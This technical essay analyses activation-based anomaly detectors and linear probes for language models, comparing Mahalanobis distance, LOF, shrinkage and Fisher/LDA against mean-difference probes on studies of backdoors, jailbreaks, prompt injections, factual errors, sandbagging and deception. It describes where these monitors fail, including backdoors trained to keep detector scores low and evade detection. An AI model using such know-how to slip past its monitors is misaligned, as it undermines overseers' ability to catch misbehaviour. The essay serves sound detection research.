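The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, illustrates the aim in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* with a diamond in a vault. A machine-learning model predicts what the vault's cameras will see. It predicts a picture of the diamond both when the diamond stays there and when someone tampers with the cameras so that it only appears to stay. The two predictions look the same, but the model may have computed them differently. A detector fitted only to ordinary cases might pick up the difference,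 even if nobody has specified what tampering looks like.

### Distance in units of the data's own spread

If μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the trusted activations, the Mahalanobis distance of a new activation x is

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

The whitened activation Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ) has a squared length of (x − μ)ᵀ Σ^(−1/2) Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ), which is d(x)², so Mahalanobis distance is Euclidean distance from the mean after whitening. (A later section applies the same rescaling to cosine similarity.) With principal components u₁, u₂, … and variances λ₁, λ₂, … along them, the squared distance is

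d(x)² = (u₁·(x − μ))²/λ₁ + (u₂·(x − μ))²/λ₂ + …

Each term is the squared number of standard deviations between x and the mean in one direction. Suppose the trusted activations have a standard deviation of 100 in one direction and 0.1 in another. A shift of 1 unit from the mean in either direction adds 1 to the squared Euclidean distance. The same shift adds 0.0001 to the squared Mahalanobis distance in the first direction and 100 in the second. Subtracting μ also removes the mean offset, so with the right μ and Σ this score avoids both forms of anisotropy.

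A Mahalanobis detector can be used without knowing the direction of an anomaly, but this makes it less sensitive to a shift in any single direction. With 4,096 directions and Gaussian data, a harmless activation has an average squared distance of 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. An anomaly that shifts one direction by 5 standard deviations adds only 25 to this average, which gives an AUROC of 0.58. A shift of 10 standard deviations gives 0.78, and a shift of 20 gives 0.999. A linear probe along the right direction would exceed 0.99 with a shift of 5.

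### Estimating the covariance

In practice Σ is estimated from a sample, and inverting it magnifies the errors in its smallest eigenvalues. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard result to show how large these errors are. If the true covariance is the identity, the eigenvalues estimated from n samples in d dimensions spread from (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))², although all of them should be 1.

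| Samples per dimension | Smallest eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue | Largest inflation after inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 | 2.9 | 11.7 times |
| 10 | 0.47 | 1.7 | 2.1 times |
| 100 | 0.81 | 1.2 | 1.2 times |

With two samples per dimension, the detector therefore overstates some squared distances nearly twelvefold. This happens in directions where the sampled trusted activations happened to vary little. New harmless activations vary normally in those directions, so their average squared distance is about twice that of the activations used to estimate Σ. An operator who set the threshold on those same activations would flag almost everything. Setting it on held-out trusted activations corrects the false-alarm rate but does not remove the noise in the ranking.

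Shrinkage reduces that noise. It replaces the sample covariance S with

(1 − α)S + αmI

where m is the average eigenvalue of S, I is the identity matrix and α lies between 0 and 1. The Ledoit–Wolf method chooses α from the data, by dividing an estimate of the sampling noise in S by the squared distance between S and mI. When the true covariance is the identity, all of the spread is noise, so α comes out close to 1 and the estimate is nearly correct.

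Shrinkage discards some of the real difference between quiet and noisy directions, and dominant directions make this worse by raising m. For example, if 999 coordinates have a variance of about 1 and one has a variance of 10,000, m is about 11. Shrinkage with α at 0.1 then raises the variance of a very quiet direction from 0.01 to 1.1, so a shift along it counts for about a hundredth of what it should. Standardizing the coordinates before shrinking, as Bhandari and colleagues do, prevents this if the excess variance belongs to individual coordinates.

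A simpler option is a diagonal covariance matrix, which keeps each coordinate's variance and sets all covariances to zero. A few hundred examples are enough to estimate it, but like standardization, it ignores correlations between coordinates.

The third option is to project the activations onto the top k principal components and estimate the covariance there. This makes estimation easy and dilutes the signal less. With 50 directions instead of 4,096, a shift of 5 standard deviations gives an AUROC of 0.93, provided the shift lies within those 50. If the shift lies outside them, the detector performs at chance. Projection therefore misses shifts in the discarded low-variance directions, which Mahalanobis distance is meant to make easier to detect.

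Tests on familiar data can hide this loss. Bhandari and colleagues trained nonlinear probes on Gemma-2-2b to detect wrong answers to trivia questions from TriviaQA, then tested them on PopQA, which contains questions about obscure entities. Probes using 64 of the 2,304 directions kept 85% of their above-chance AUROC on TriviaQA but only 56% on PopQA. With 16 directions, they kept 72% on TriviaQA and were no longer significantly better than chance on PopQA.

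### Quirky language models

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested anomaly detectors on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B models that they had fine-tuned on true-or-false questions about arithmetic, cities, science and other subjects. Each prompt named a character, and the models learned to answer correctly for 16 "Alice-like" names and to follow an unreliable rule for 16 "Bob-like" names.

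The trusted data contained only Alice-like prompts from the easiest quarter of the questions and used four of the names. The test used the hardest quarter and new names of both kinds, and the detector had to rank Bob-like prompts as more anomalous than Alice-like ones. An earlier version used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by flagging prompts that lacked the name "Alice". Adding names made detection harder, or at least no easier, on most tasks.

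One alternative to Mahalanobis distance was the local outlier factor (LOF), which compares the density of stored activations around a new one with the density around its nearest neighbours:

LOF(x) = average density around x's neighbours / density around x

A value near 1 is normal. If x is 10 units from its neighbours and they are 5 units from theirs, the value is about 2. This method doesn't need a covariance matrix, and it works when the trusted data forms several clusters of different tightness. But with Euclidean distance, noisy directions still dominate the value.

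The table gives AUROCs for scores combined across layers. The Mistral figures come from the *MAD research update*, an earlier account of the experiments by EleutherAI, where Johnston and Belrose work. The Llama figures come from Johnston and colleagues. The "hemisphere" task is to identify which hemisphere a city is in, and the "inference" task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

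| Task | Mistral, Mahalanobis | Mistral, top components | Mistral, LOF | Llama, Mahalanobis | Llama, LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.919 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 0.934 | 0.999 | 0.964 | 1.000 |
| Hemisphere | 0.988 | 0.754 | 0.846 | 0.517 | 0.583 |
| Inference | 0.568 | 0.673 | 0.513 | 0.532 | 0.558 |
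| Average of all tasks | 0.871 | 0.796 | 0.846 | 0.741 | 0.762 |

It is still unclear whether Mahalanobis distance or LOF works better. On Mistral, the later paper reports an average of 0.816 for the Mahalanobis detector, below LOF's. The paper's task-by-task results for the Mahalanobis detector mostly use a single layer, which may explain the lower average.

All three scores worked on arithmetic. On the other tasks, the results depended on the model. Llama never learned to treat the two groups of names differently on hemisphere, inference and SciQ (science questions), so there was little to detect. Without those tasks, its average Mahalanobis AUROC rises from 0.741 to 0.86. But Llama did learn the unreliable rules for judging city populations and the sentiment of a text, and the detector scored only 0.491 and 0.541 on them. With Mistral, it scored 1.000 on population.

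EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* concludes that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods do not reliably detect. EleutherAI also tried two other representations of Llama's activations, including sparse autoencoder features, but the scores hardly changed. It then gave the work lower priority.

In some of the failures, the models' internal states contained the information but the score did not reflect it. On Mistral's inference task, Johnston and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.957 by applying LOF to estimates of how much each attention head had influenced the answer. They also tested a method called quantum entropy, which whitens a batch of unlabelled test activations with the trusted covariance, finds the direction in which the whitened activations vary most, and gives that direction extra weight in the distance. On Mistral's sentiment task,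 this raised the AUROC to 0.975, compared with 0.718 for Mahalanobis distance at a single layer. Such a gain would make sense if the anomalies shifted the activations in only a few directions, and thousands of other directions had obscured that shift in the Mahalanobis distance. The method needs a batch that already contains anomalies, so it cannot catch the first one.

### Changes between layers

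Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, built a detector that needs only 200 clean examples. That is far too few for a full covariance in 4,096 dimensions, so they use a diagonal one. At the last token of the prompt, the detector takes the change from each layer to the next, δₗ = hₗ₊₁ − hₗ, where hₗ is the activation after layer l. It standardizes each coordinate of this change and computes the length of the result:

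sₗ = ‖(δₗ − μₗ)/σₗ‖

Subtracting consecutive layers also cancels any mean offset or massive activation that persists from one layer to the next. The scores from all layers form a vector of 28 to 48 numbers, depending on the model. The final score is this vector's Mahalanobis distance from the average clean vector, using a Ledoit–Wolf covariance. With so few dimensions, 200 examples are enough for a usable estimate.

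Min and colleagues tested four models on three kinds of threat. The first was backdoors, hidden triggers that make a fine-tuned model insult the user or refuse a harmless request. They trained 14 backdoored versions of each model. On average, 0.9% of attacks got through on Qwen2.5-7B, 0.7% on Gemma-2-9B, 9.4% on Llama-3-8B and 6.8% on Qwen2.5-14B. Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B each had one backdoor that let at least 77% of attacks through. Min and colleagues exclude these two backdoors because the models were already misbehaving on clean inputs, which lowers the averages to 4.2% and 1.3%.

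The other two threats were jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that the model has to process.

| Share flagged | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak: "do anything now" role-play | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Jailbreak: optimized gibberish suffix | 65.5% | 84.5% | 99% | 99% |
| Jailbreak: softer role-play | 62% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
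| Harmful request without a jailbreak | 27% | 65% | 61% | 92% |
| Injected text instruction | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Injected code, in questions about code | 43% | 88% | 91% | 100% |
| Clean prompts in the jailbreak test | 13% | 16.5% | 17% | 22% |

On Llama the detector mainly responded to unusual wording. It flagged plainly harmful requests only about twice as often as clean prompts. On every model it detected 100% of the code injected into emails, but code injected among other code was harder to detect. The method also failed to predict wrong answers on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions but need not look unusual (AUROCs between 0.475 and 0.580).

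The threshold was set for a 10% false alarm rate, but average rates ranged from 12% to 22% across models and threats. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, a rate of 15% means about 150 false alarms for each attack. Min and colleagues attribute the excess to chance variation in a sample of 200, but chance should produce rates below the target as often as above it, and every model's average was above. The calibration procedure is another likely cause. It leaves out each example in turn when estimating the covariance of the layer scores, but not when computing the means and standard deviations of the coordinates. Calibration examples therefore look slightly more normal than new ones, which makes the threshold too low.

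An attacker who knows the detector can train a backdoor to keep the score low. When training pushed strongly for low scores, the detector missed 76.5% of attacks with one type of trigger on Llama, but at most 16.5% with two other types. When training pushed moderately, the full detector, which reads all layers, missed at most 15.5% of attacks, while a version that read only one late layer missed between 35% and 98.5%.

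### Do anomalies lie in quiet directions?

Min and colleagues justify their scaling by saying that the most revealing anomalies appear in low-variance dimensions. They did not run the detector without the scaling, so their results don't test this claim. The quirky models provide a better test, but the results are mixed.

On Mistral's hemisphere task, dropping everything outside the top components reduced the AUROC from 0.988 to 0.754, so much of the signal was in the quieter directions. On multiplication the top components were sufficient, and on inference they worked better than the full space. EleutherAI also plotted Mistral's activations on the population task and found that the leading principal component separated normal from anomalous examples. (If the plotted data included the anomalies, the anomalies may themselves have made that component large. A direction can be quiet in trusted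 data and noisy once an attack starts using it.)

Further evidence comes from a measure of how far apart the two groups of test activations lie, the squared distance between their averages divided by their total variance:

separation = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / tr Σ

Here Σ is the covariance of both groups together. The measure does no rescaling, so shifts along low-variance directions barely affect it. A shift of 20 standard deviations along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1 is only 2 units long. If the total variance is 4,096, the separation is about 0.001, although a Mahalanobis detector with the right covariance would easily detect the shift. If such cases were common, the detectors should often have succeeded at low separation. But Johnston and colleagues found no detector that performed well with a separation below 0.01, and few that performed badly above 0.1. Mahalanobis and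 LOF scores also had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers. So in these models, the detectors mostly caught anomalies that were already visible in unscaled distances.

### Harmless novelty

A direction can have low variance just because the trusted data lacked variety. Suppose all the trusted prompts are in English, and a direction encoding language has a standard deviation of 0.1 among them. If a French prompt shifts it by 2 units, the prompt's squared distance rises by 400. In the 4,096-dimensional example above, a threshold that flags 5% of trusted prompts would flag more than 99% of French ones. An attack that shifted a single direction by 10 standard deviations would add only 100, so it would score lower than an ordinary French question.

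The SciQ task may be a real case. The correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. At a single layer of Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.384, so correct answering usually looked more anomalous than the unreliable rule. Johnston and colleagues suggest that the change in labels may have contributed. But the population task had the same change, and Mistral's detector scored 1.000 there. In EleutherAI's plots, the shift from easy to hard questions ran mostly along the second principal component, away from the anomaly.

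These AUROCs also do not reflect any shift shared by the two groups of hard questions, so a threshold set on easy questions could still have flagged most of the hard ones. Min and colleagues found that calibration on general instructions did not carry over to email or code, and they had to recalibrate for each.

Adding varied examples to the trusted data reduces false alarms, but it also makes attacks that shift the same directions harder to detect. For example, if French prompts raise the standard deviation of the language direction to 2, a shift of 2 units along it adds only 1 to the squared distance, whether the shift comes from a harmless French prompt or an attack.

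Using labelled harmful examples avoids that trade-off, but the method is then no longer a pure anomaly detector. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) projects activations into a low-dimensional subspace and estimates one mean and covariance for benign instructions and another for malicious ones. It adds a small multiple of the identity to each covariance to keep the inverse stable. As the model writes its answer, the system subtracts the squared Mahalanobis distance to the malicious mean from the squared distance to the benign mean, and averages the result over tokens and layers. Novelty unrelated to harm tends to add similar amounts to both distances, so much of it cancels.

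The geometric score alone still had a false-positive rate of 18.4% on harmless prompts, many of which sounded dangerous. Liu and colleagues reduced this rate to 1.0% by having a language model review each alarm before the system stopped the answer. If the two classes had the same covariance, the quadratic terms in the difference would cancel, leaving a linear probe along the Fisher direction.

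## Probes for factual errors: mean difference against covariance-adjusted directions

A mean-difference probe does not account for how much the activations vary in each direction. The Fisher direction corrects for this with the inverse covariance matrix, which takes far more data to estimate. Factual errors are a good test of whether the correction is worth the extra data, because question-answering benchmarks supply plenty of labelled examples.

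### Deriving the two directions

Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the class averages, δ = μ₁ − μ₀ their difference, and Σ the covariance within each class, assumed to be the same for both. A probe with weights w puts the average scores of the two classes w·δ apart, and its scores have variance wᵀΣw within a class. Its signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

SNR(w) = w·δ / √(wᵀΣw)

If the noise is equal in every direction, the denominator depends only on the length of w, and the best choice is w = δ, the mean difference. Otherwise, substitute v = Σ^(1/2)w, which turns the ratio into v·(Σ^(−1/2)δ) / ‖v‖. This is largest when v points along Σ^(−1/2)δ. Converting back to w gives the Fisher direction:

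w = Σ⁻¹δ

Its SNR is √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), the Mahalanobis distance between the class averages.

Suppose a factual error raises each of two uncorrelated coordinates by 1, and their standard deviations are 10 and 0.5.

| Probe | Weights | Class gap | Noise | SNR | AUROC | Detection at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | (1, 1) | 2 | 10.01 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 7% |
| Fisher direction | (0.01, 4) | 4.01 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.92 | 64% |

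The Fisher direction gives the quiet coordinate 400 times the weight of the noisy one. Standardizing the activations and then taking the mean difference would work about as well here, because the coordinates are uncorrelated.

### Correlated noise

Standardizing each coordinate does not remove noise that coordinates share. Suppose two coordinates both have a standard deviation of 1 within each class and a correlation of 0.9, and an error raises only the first, by 1. The mean difference is (1, 0), with an SNR of 1 and an AUROC of 0.76. The Fisher direction is proportional to (1, −0.9). The second coordinate contains no information about errors on its own, but it shares most of the first coordinate's noise, so subtracting 0.9 times the second from the first reduces the noise standard deviation from 1 to 0.44 and raises the AUROC to 0.95.

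Marks and Tegmark (2023) described this situation in *The Geometry of Truth*, which studies how LLaMA-2 models represent simple true and false statements, such as claims about which country a city is in. They called the mean difference a mass-mean probe and added a version multiplied by Σ⁻¹, which coincides with LDA. They mainly wanted to find the direction in which a model represents truth. In the example, that direction is (1, 0), although (1, −0.9) is a better detector. Logistic regression also tilts away from the truth direction because doing so reduces interference from other features, and Marks and Tegmark considered this a weakness for their purpose.

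They recommended the covariance correction only for test data from the same distribution as the training data. In the example, if the correlation disappears in new data, the Fisher probe's noise rises to 1.35 and its AUROC falls to 0.70, while the mean difference probe's AUROC stays at 0.76.

### When rescaling changes a probe

Centering, standardization and whitening all replace an activation x with x′ = Ax + c, where A is an invertible matrix. The mean difference becomes Aδ and the covariance becomes AΣAᵀ, so the new Fisher direction is

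w′ = (AΣAᵀ)⁻¹Aδ = (Aᵀ)⁻¹Σ⁻¹δ = (Aᵀ)⁻¹w

The new score is w′·x′ = w·x + a constant. LDA therefore ranks every input as before, and its threshold shifts by that constant. Sample means and covariances transform the same way, so this holds for any dataset with an invertible covariance.

Logistic regression without a penalty has the same property. Its fitted weights are the ones that make the training labels most probable, and that probability depends only on the scores. An invertible rescaling doesn't change which linear scores are possible, so the best fit produces the same scores as before. Whitening therefore cannot, in principle, improve either probe.

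The mean-difference probe's score depends on how the activations are rescaled. If A is the rescaling matrix and δ is the difference between the class means, the score is δᵀAᵀAx plus a constant. Whitening with the within-class covariance Σ gives AᵀA = Σ⁻¹, so the mean difference of whitened activations is equivalent to the Fisher direction, Σ⁻¹δ, on the original activations. Whitening with the covariance of both classes together gives the same direction, because the extra term from the gap between the classes changes only the vector's length.

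Rescaling also matters when logistic regression has an L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖² to the loss. To make the score vary by 1 along a direction with a standard deviation of 10, the probe needs a weight of 0.1, which adds 0.01 to ‖w‖². Along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1, it needs a weight of 10, which adds 100. The penalty is therefore 10,000 times as large for the low-variance direction. After whitening, the penalty is the same for both. This helps when low-variance directions contain real signal and there is enough data to find it, but otherwise it makes the probe fit more noise.

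Early stopping has a similar effect to a penalty. With balanced classes, training that starts from zero weights first moves the weights along the mean difference, and usually learns to use low-variance directions only later. A very strong penalty also leaves the weights pointing along the mean difference. Most logistic regression probes in practice therefore fall between the mean difference and the unpenalized fit, at a point that depends on the penalty, the stopping time and the scaling of the activations.

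With fewer examples than coordinates, the sample covariance has no inverse, so plain LDA can't be used. Logistic regression can then usually separate the training classes perfectly. When it does, it has no finite best fit, because larger weights always lower the loss. As Marks and Tegmark note, it converges to the separator with the widest margin. Margins are distances, so they depend on how the activations are scaled.

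### Three models trained on TriviaQA

Bhandari and colleagues compared these probes on Gemma-2-2b, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. For each of 20,000 TriviaQA questions, they sampled 32 answers from each model and marked them right or wrong by matching them against reference answers. They then appended the word "True" or "False" to each answer and read the activation at that word. The probe's task was to detect whether the appended word was correct, so the positive class was right answers followed by "True" and wrong answers followed by "False". Because they balanced the four combinations of right or wrong answer and appended word, neither the answer's length or style nor the appended word alone could predict the label.

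Each probe was trained only on TriviaQA, at the layer where it had the best validation AUROC. It was then applied unchanged to HaluEval, a benchmark of hallucinated answers, and to PopQA's questions about obscure entities. The neural network probe had three hidden layers with 256, 64 and 32 units.

| Model | Probe | TriviaQA (validation) | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Mean difference | 0.66 | 0.62 | not significant |
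| Gemma | Logistic regression | 0.73 | 0.67 | not significant |
| Gemma | LDA | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Gemma | Neural network | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Llama | Mean difference | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Llama | Logistic regression | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Llama | LDA | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Llama | Neural network | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Qwen | Mean difference | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Qwen | Logistic regression | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
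| Qwen | LDA | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Qwen | Neural network | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

On TriviaQA, LDA beat the mean difference by 0.10 to 0.16. The mean difference used raw activations, while logistic regression used standardized ones and LDA gives the same scores with either. Part of the mean difference's deficit could therefore come from a few high-variance coordinates, an effect that standardization would have removed.

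LDA's gain over the raw mean difference appears to come from the correlations between coordinates, as in the second worked example. Bhandari and colleagues also fitted LDA with a diagonal covariance, which divides each coordinate of the mean difference by that coordinate's variance. This is the same probe as a mean difference on activations standardized within each class. Its validation AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.65, no better overall than the 0.54 to 0.66 of the raw mean difference, while LDA with the full covariance reached 0.61 to 0.77.

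Logistic regression scored 0.03 to 0.04 below LDA on validation, although the two should nearly agree on this much data. Its penalty was too weak to matter with more than 600,000 examples. More likely, the optimizer had not converged within its limit of 2,000 iterations. Standardization leaves correlations between features in place, and strong correlations slow this kind of training.

### The exception: Qwen on PopQA

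On PopQA, the mean difference probe for Qwen scored 0.67, higher than logistic regression, LDA and the neural network. It was also the best linear probe for Qwen on HaluEval. On TriviaQA, however, it was the worst of Qwen's four probes, so a developer could not have predicted the other two results from that dataset.

When a name in PopQA was ambiguous, Qwen often asked which person or thing the name referred to. These requests made up 15.6% of its PopQA answers but only 1.2% of its training answers, and the matching procedure counted them as wrong. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama asked for clarification even more often, in 21.7% of its answers, and its mean difference was the weakest of its four probes.

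A change in covariance is another possible cause. The Fisher direction relies on noise patterns measured on TriviaQA, and if those patterns differ on PopQA, the correction adds noise instead of cancelling it. Comparing the within-class covariances of the two datasets would test this, but Bhandari and colleagues do not report them.

### Does a better covariance estimate close the gap?

In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) argue that researchers have overestimated the need for complex probes. They recorded activations from Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B at the last token of prewritten factual and hallucinated responses from three datasets. The table gives averages over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

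| Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.834 |
| Mean difference and four further directions | 0.891 |
| LDA with shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression with a strong L2 penalty | 0.952 |
| Small neural network | 0.952 |
| Whitening, then logistic regression with an L2 penalty | 0.790 |

They report that LDA with shrinkage closes about 73% of the gap between the mean difference and logistic regression, (0.920 − 0.834)/(0.952 − 0.834), and conclude that apparent complexity mostly reflects the difficulty of estimating a covariance matrix. Both ends of that gap are linear probes, so the figure is not direct evidence about non-linear ones. This is easy to miss because one of the paper's tables labels the mean difference "Fisher". The better evidence for their view is that the neural network never differed from logistic regression by more than 0.002, so there was no non-linear advantage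 to explain.

When Lee and colleagues removed the mean-difference direction from the activations, detection fell to 0.499. This drop is guaranteed for a linear probe, although they take it as proof that the direction is necessary. Once the direction is gone, the two classes have the same average, and the best fit to the training data sets every weight to zero. In the example with correlated noise, removing (1, 0) leaves only the second coordinate, which is useless alone but helped raise the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.95 when combined with the first.

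The fall from 0.952 to 0.790 after whitening shows how much the penalty depends on scaling. Each training split had 3,300 to 16,000 examples for about 4,000 dimensions, or 0.8 to 4.5 examples per dimension. In the standardized activations, the penalty had suppressed the poorly estimated low-variance directions, but after whitening it no longer did. With 200 examples or fewer, even logistic regression did worse than a method restricted to three directions, the first of which is the mean difference, but it did better from 500 examples on.

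Bhandari and colleagues reply that error in estimating the covariance cannot explain why their neural network beat LDA by 0.05 to 0.10 on held-out TriviaQA questions. They had 280 to 600 training examples per dimension, enough that if the true covariance were the identity, its estimated eigenvalues would lie within about 10% of 1.

They also measured how much the amount of data matters, by fitting LDA to a subsample of 20,000 examples.

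| Model | LDA, 20,000 examples | LDA, all 1.22 million | Neural network | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.557 | 0.610 | 0.687 | 41% |
| Qwen | 0.599 | 0.632 | 0.732 | 25% |

The scores are for held-out TriviaQA questions. More data closed part of the gap, which partly supports Lee and colleagues. With all the data, however, the Ledoit–Wolf method applied almost no shrinkage, and tuning the amount on validation data changed the test AUROC by at most 0.010.

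The figure of 280 to 600 examples per dimension somewhat overstates how precisely the covariance was estimated, because the examples are not independent. They come from only 20,000 questions, or 7 to 10 per dimension, and answers to the same question produce similar activations. But the validation set used different questions, so if the covariance estimate had overfitted to the training questions, shrinkage should have helped more than it did.

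A stronger objection is that the labeling could give both classes the same mean. Suppose the activation at the appended word encodes whether the answer is right as +1 or −1 on one coordinate, and whether the word is "True" or "False" as +1 or −1 on another. The positive examples then lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the negative ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes average (0, 0), so the mean difference and the Fisher direction are zero no matter how much data there is. A neural network can still solve the task by checking whether the two signs match, and Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their network may be doing this.

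LDA still did better than chance, so the models must compute some of the agreement themselves. The neural network's remaining advantage may come from the way the task combines two simple signals. If so, it is weak evidence about whether factual correctness itself needs a non-linear probe. Training all four probes on ordinary right-or-wrong labels at the same token would settle this for these models. Bhandari and colleagues trained probes on such labels, but at the answer's last token, and they give test scores only for the neural networks. Those networks transferred worse than the ones trained on balanced labels in five of six cases.

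The two studies are therefore compatible. The study that found no non-linear advantage used prewritten responses with ordinary labels, while the one that found an advantage used the models' own answers with combined labels. Only the second setting resembles live monitoring. When Lee and colleagues applied a mean difference from prewritten TruthfulQA answers to answers that Qwen had generated itself, the AUROC was 0.477, slightly below chance.

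### How published deception probes scale activations

Many deception probes follow a method from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). The model receives the same factual statements after an instruction to be honest or dishonest, and a logistic regression is trained to predict from the activations which instruction it received. Later studies that use this method differ slightly in their preprocessing.

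| Study | Scaling of activations | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* | Standardized per coordinate on training data | λ = 10 |
| *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* | Normalized on the training distribution | λ = 10 |
| Natarajan and colleagues | Standardized per coordinate | λ = 1, the best value in a search |

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) looked for models that deliberately underperform. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) trained probes on only 306 pairs and tested them on Chinese models that give false answers about politically sensitive topics. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used about 200 facts per training set.

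Standardization does not correct for correlations, and a few hundred statements are far too few to estimate a full covariance matrix. The penalty is therefore a sensible substitute, and it makes the probe a compromise between a standardized mean difference and the Fisher direction.

The sabotage probes in *Telling FIBS* skip even per-coordinate scaling. They divide all activations at a layer by a single number, the root-mean-square length over 512 training examples. This makes layers comparable but preserves the differences in variance between directions. Training stops at the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which tends to favour high-variance directions, as explained above. These probes still outperformed text monitors given only the model's actions, so per-coordinate scaling is evidently not essential.

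Direct comparisons between mean-difference and logistic probes for deception are rare. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) compared the two on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B with four kinds of lie. In a game where the model tries to convince the user of something false about itself, the mean-difference probe scored 0.44 and the logistic probe 0.84 at two-thirds of the model's depth. At one-fifth depth, the scores were 0.62 and 0.76. On the other three kinds of lie, neither probe exceeded 0.64 at either depth, and both fell below 0.20 when the model falsely denied having hazardous knowledge.

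von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, rebuilt published probes and tested them on Llama 3.3 70B playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. Most of the logistic regression probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94. The two lowest scores, 0.55 and 0.20, came from probes that subtract the activation for one answer from that for another, such as "yes" and "no" to a single question. A difference between two single activations includes all the noise in both. But these probes also had different training data, so their failure is weak evidence against a mean difference over many examples.

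Training data may matter more for detecting deception than the choice of direction. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B while varying the wording of the honest and dishonest instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The wording explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and no other factor explained more than 3%. The researchers standardized the activations for every probe, so the experiment did not measure the effect of scaling. Probes trained and tested on the same deception dataset reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets, while the probe trained with the standard instructions averaged 0.689. The activations therefore contained a linear signal for nearly every kind of deception tested, but the probe trained on the standard data mostly missed it.

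## Predicting whether a truthfulness probe will transfer

A probe that detects one kind of falsehood may fail on another, and its accuracy on the first kind does not predict whether it will. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions of those statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, so they ranked false statements above true ones. Probes trained on the same data in the middle layers worked on both.

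Anisotropy makes a low cosine between two probes' weight vectors an unreliable sign that the probes detect different concepts, although researchers often treat it as a warning that a probe will not transfer.

### Why similar probes can have a low cosine

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained logistic regression probes on seven datasets to predict whether Qwen2.5-7B had answered a question correctly. Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5 and transferred poorly, and they conclude that each task has its own "geometry of truth". But cosine explained only 35% of the variation in how much AUROC a probe lost on another task. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, likewise write that cosines well below 1 mean "genuinely different directions". The vectors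 do differ, but this does not show that the probes score inputs differently.

Suppose activations have one coordinate with a standard deviation of 10 and 100 uncorrelated coordinates with a standard deviation of 0.01. Probes A and B both have a weight of 1 on the first coordinate and weights of +1 or −1 on the others, with the same sign on 50 of them and opposite signs on the other 50. Their cosine is 1/101, or about 0.01, yet their scores have a correlation of 0.9999 because the low-variance coordinates contribute almost nothing to the variance of the scores. If probe C has A's weights on the low-variance coordinates but −1 on the first, its cosine with A is 0.98, yet their scores have a correlation of −0.9998.

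Training produces such differences because the data barely constrain the weight on a quiet coordinate, since changing that weight hardly changes any score. Noise can also determine a weight, as when the Fisher direction in the previous section gave an uninformative coordinate a weight of −0.9. Two datasets with the same signal but different noise can therefore produce quite different weights.

### Weighting the cosine by the covariance

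Mahalanobis cosine similarity takes the spread of the data into account. For probes with weights u and v, it is

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

where Σ is the covariance of the target data, with both classes together. The numerator is the covariance of the two probes' scores, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations. The Mahalanobis cosine is therefore simply the correlation between the scores on that data, 0.9999 for A and B and −0.9998 for A and C.

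Mahalanobis distance uses Σ⁻¹, whereas this formula uses Σ, because activations and probe weights rescale in opposite ways. If a developer divides a coordinate by 10, an activation of 50 becomes 5, and a weight of 0.2 has to become 2 to keep the contribution to the score at 10. Whitening does the same in every direction:

w·x = (Σ^(1/2)w) · (Σ^(−1/2)x)

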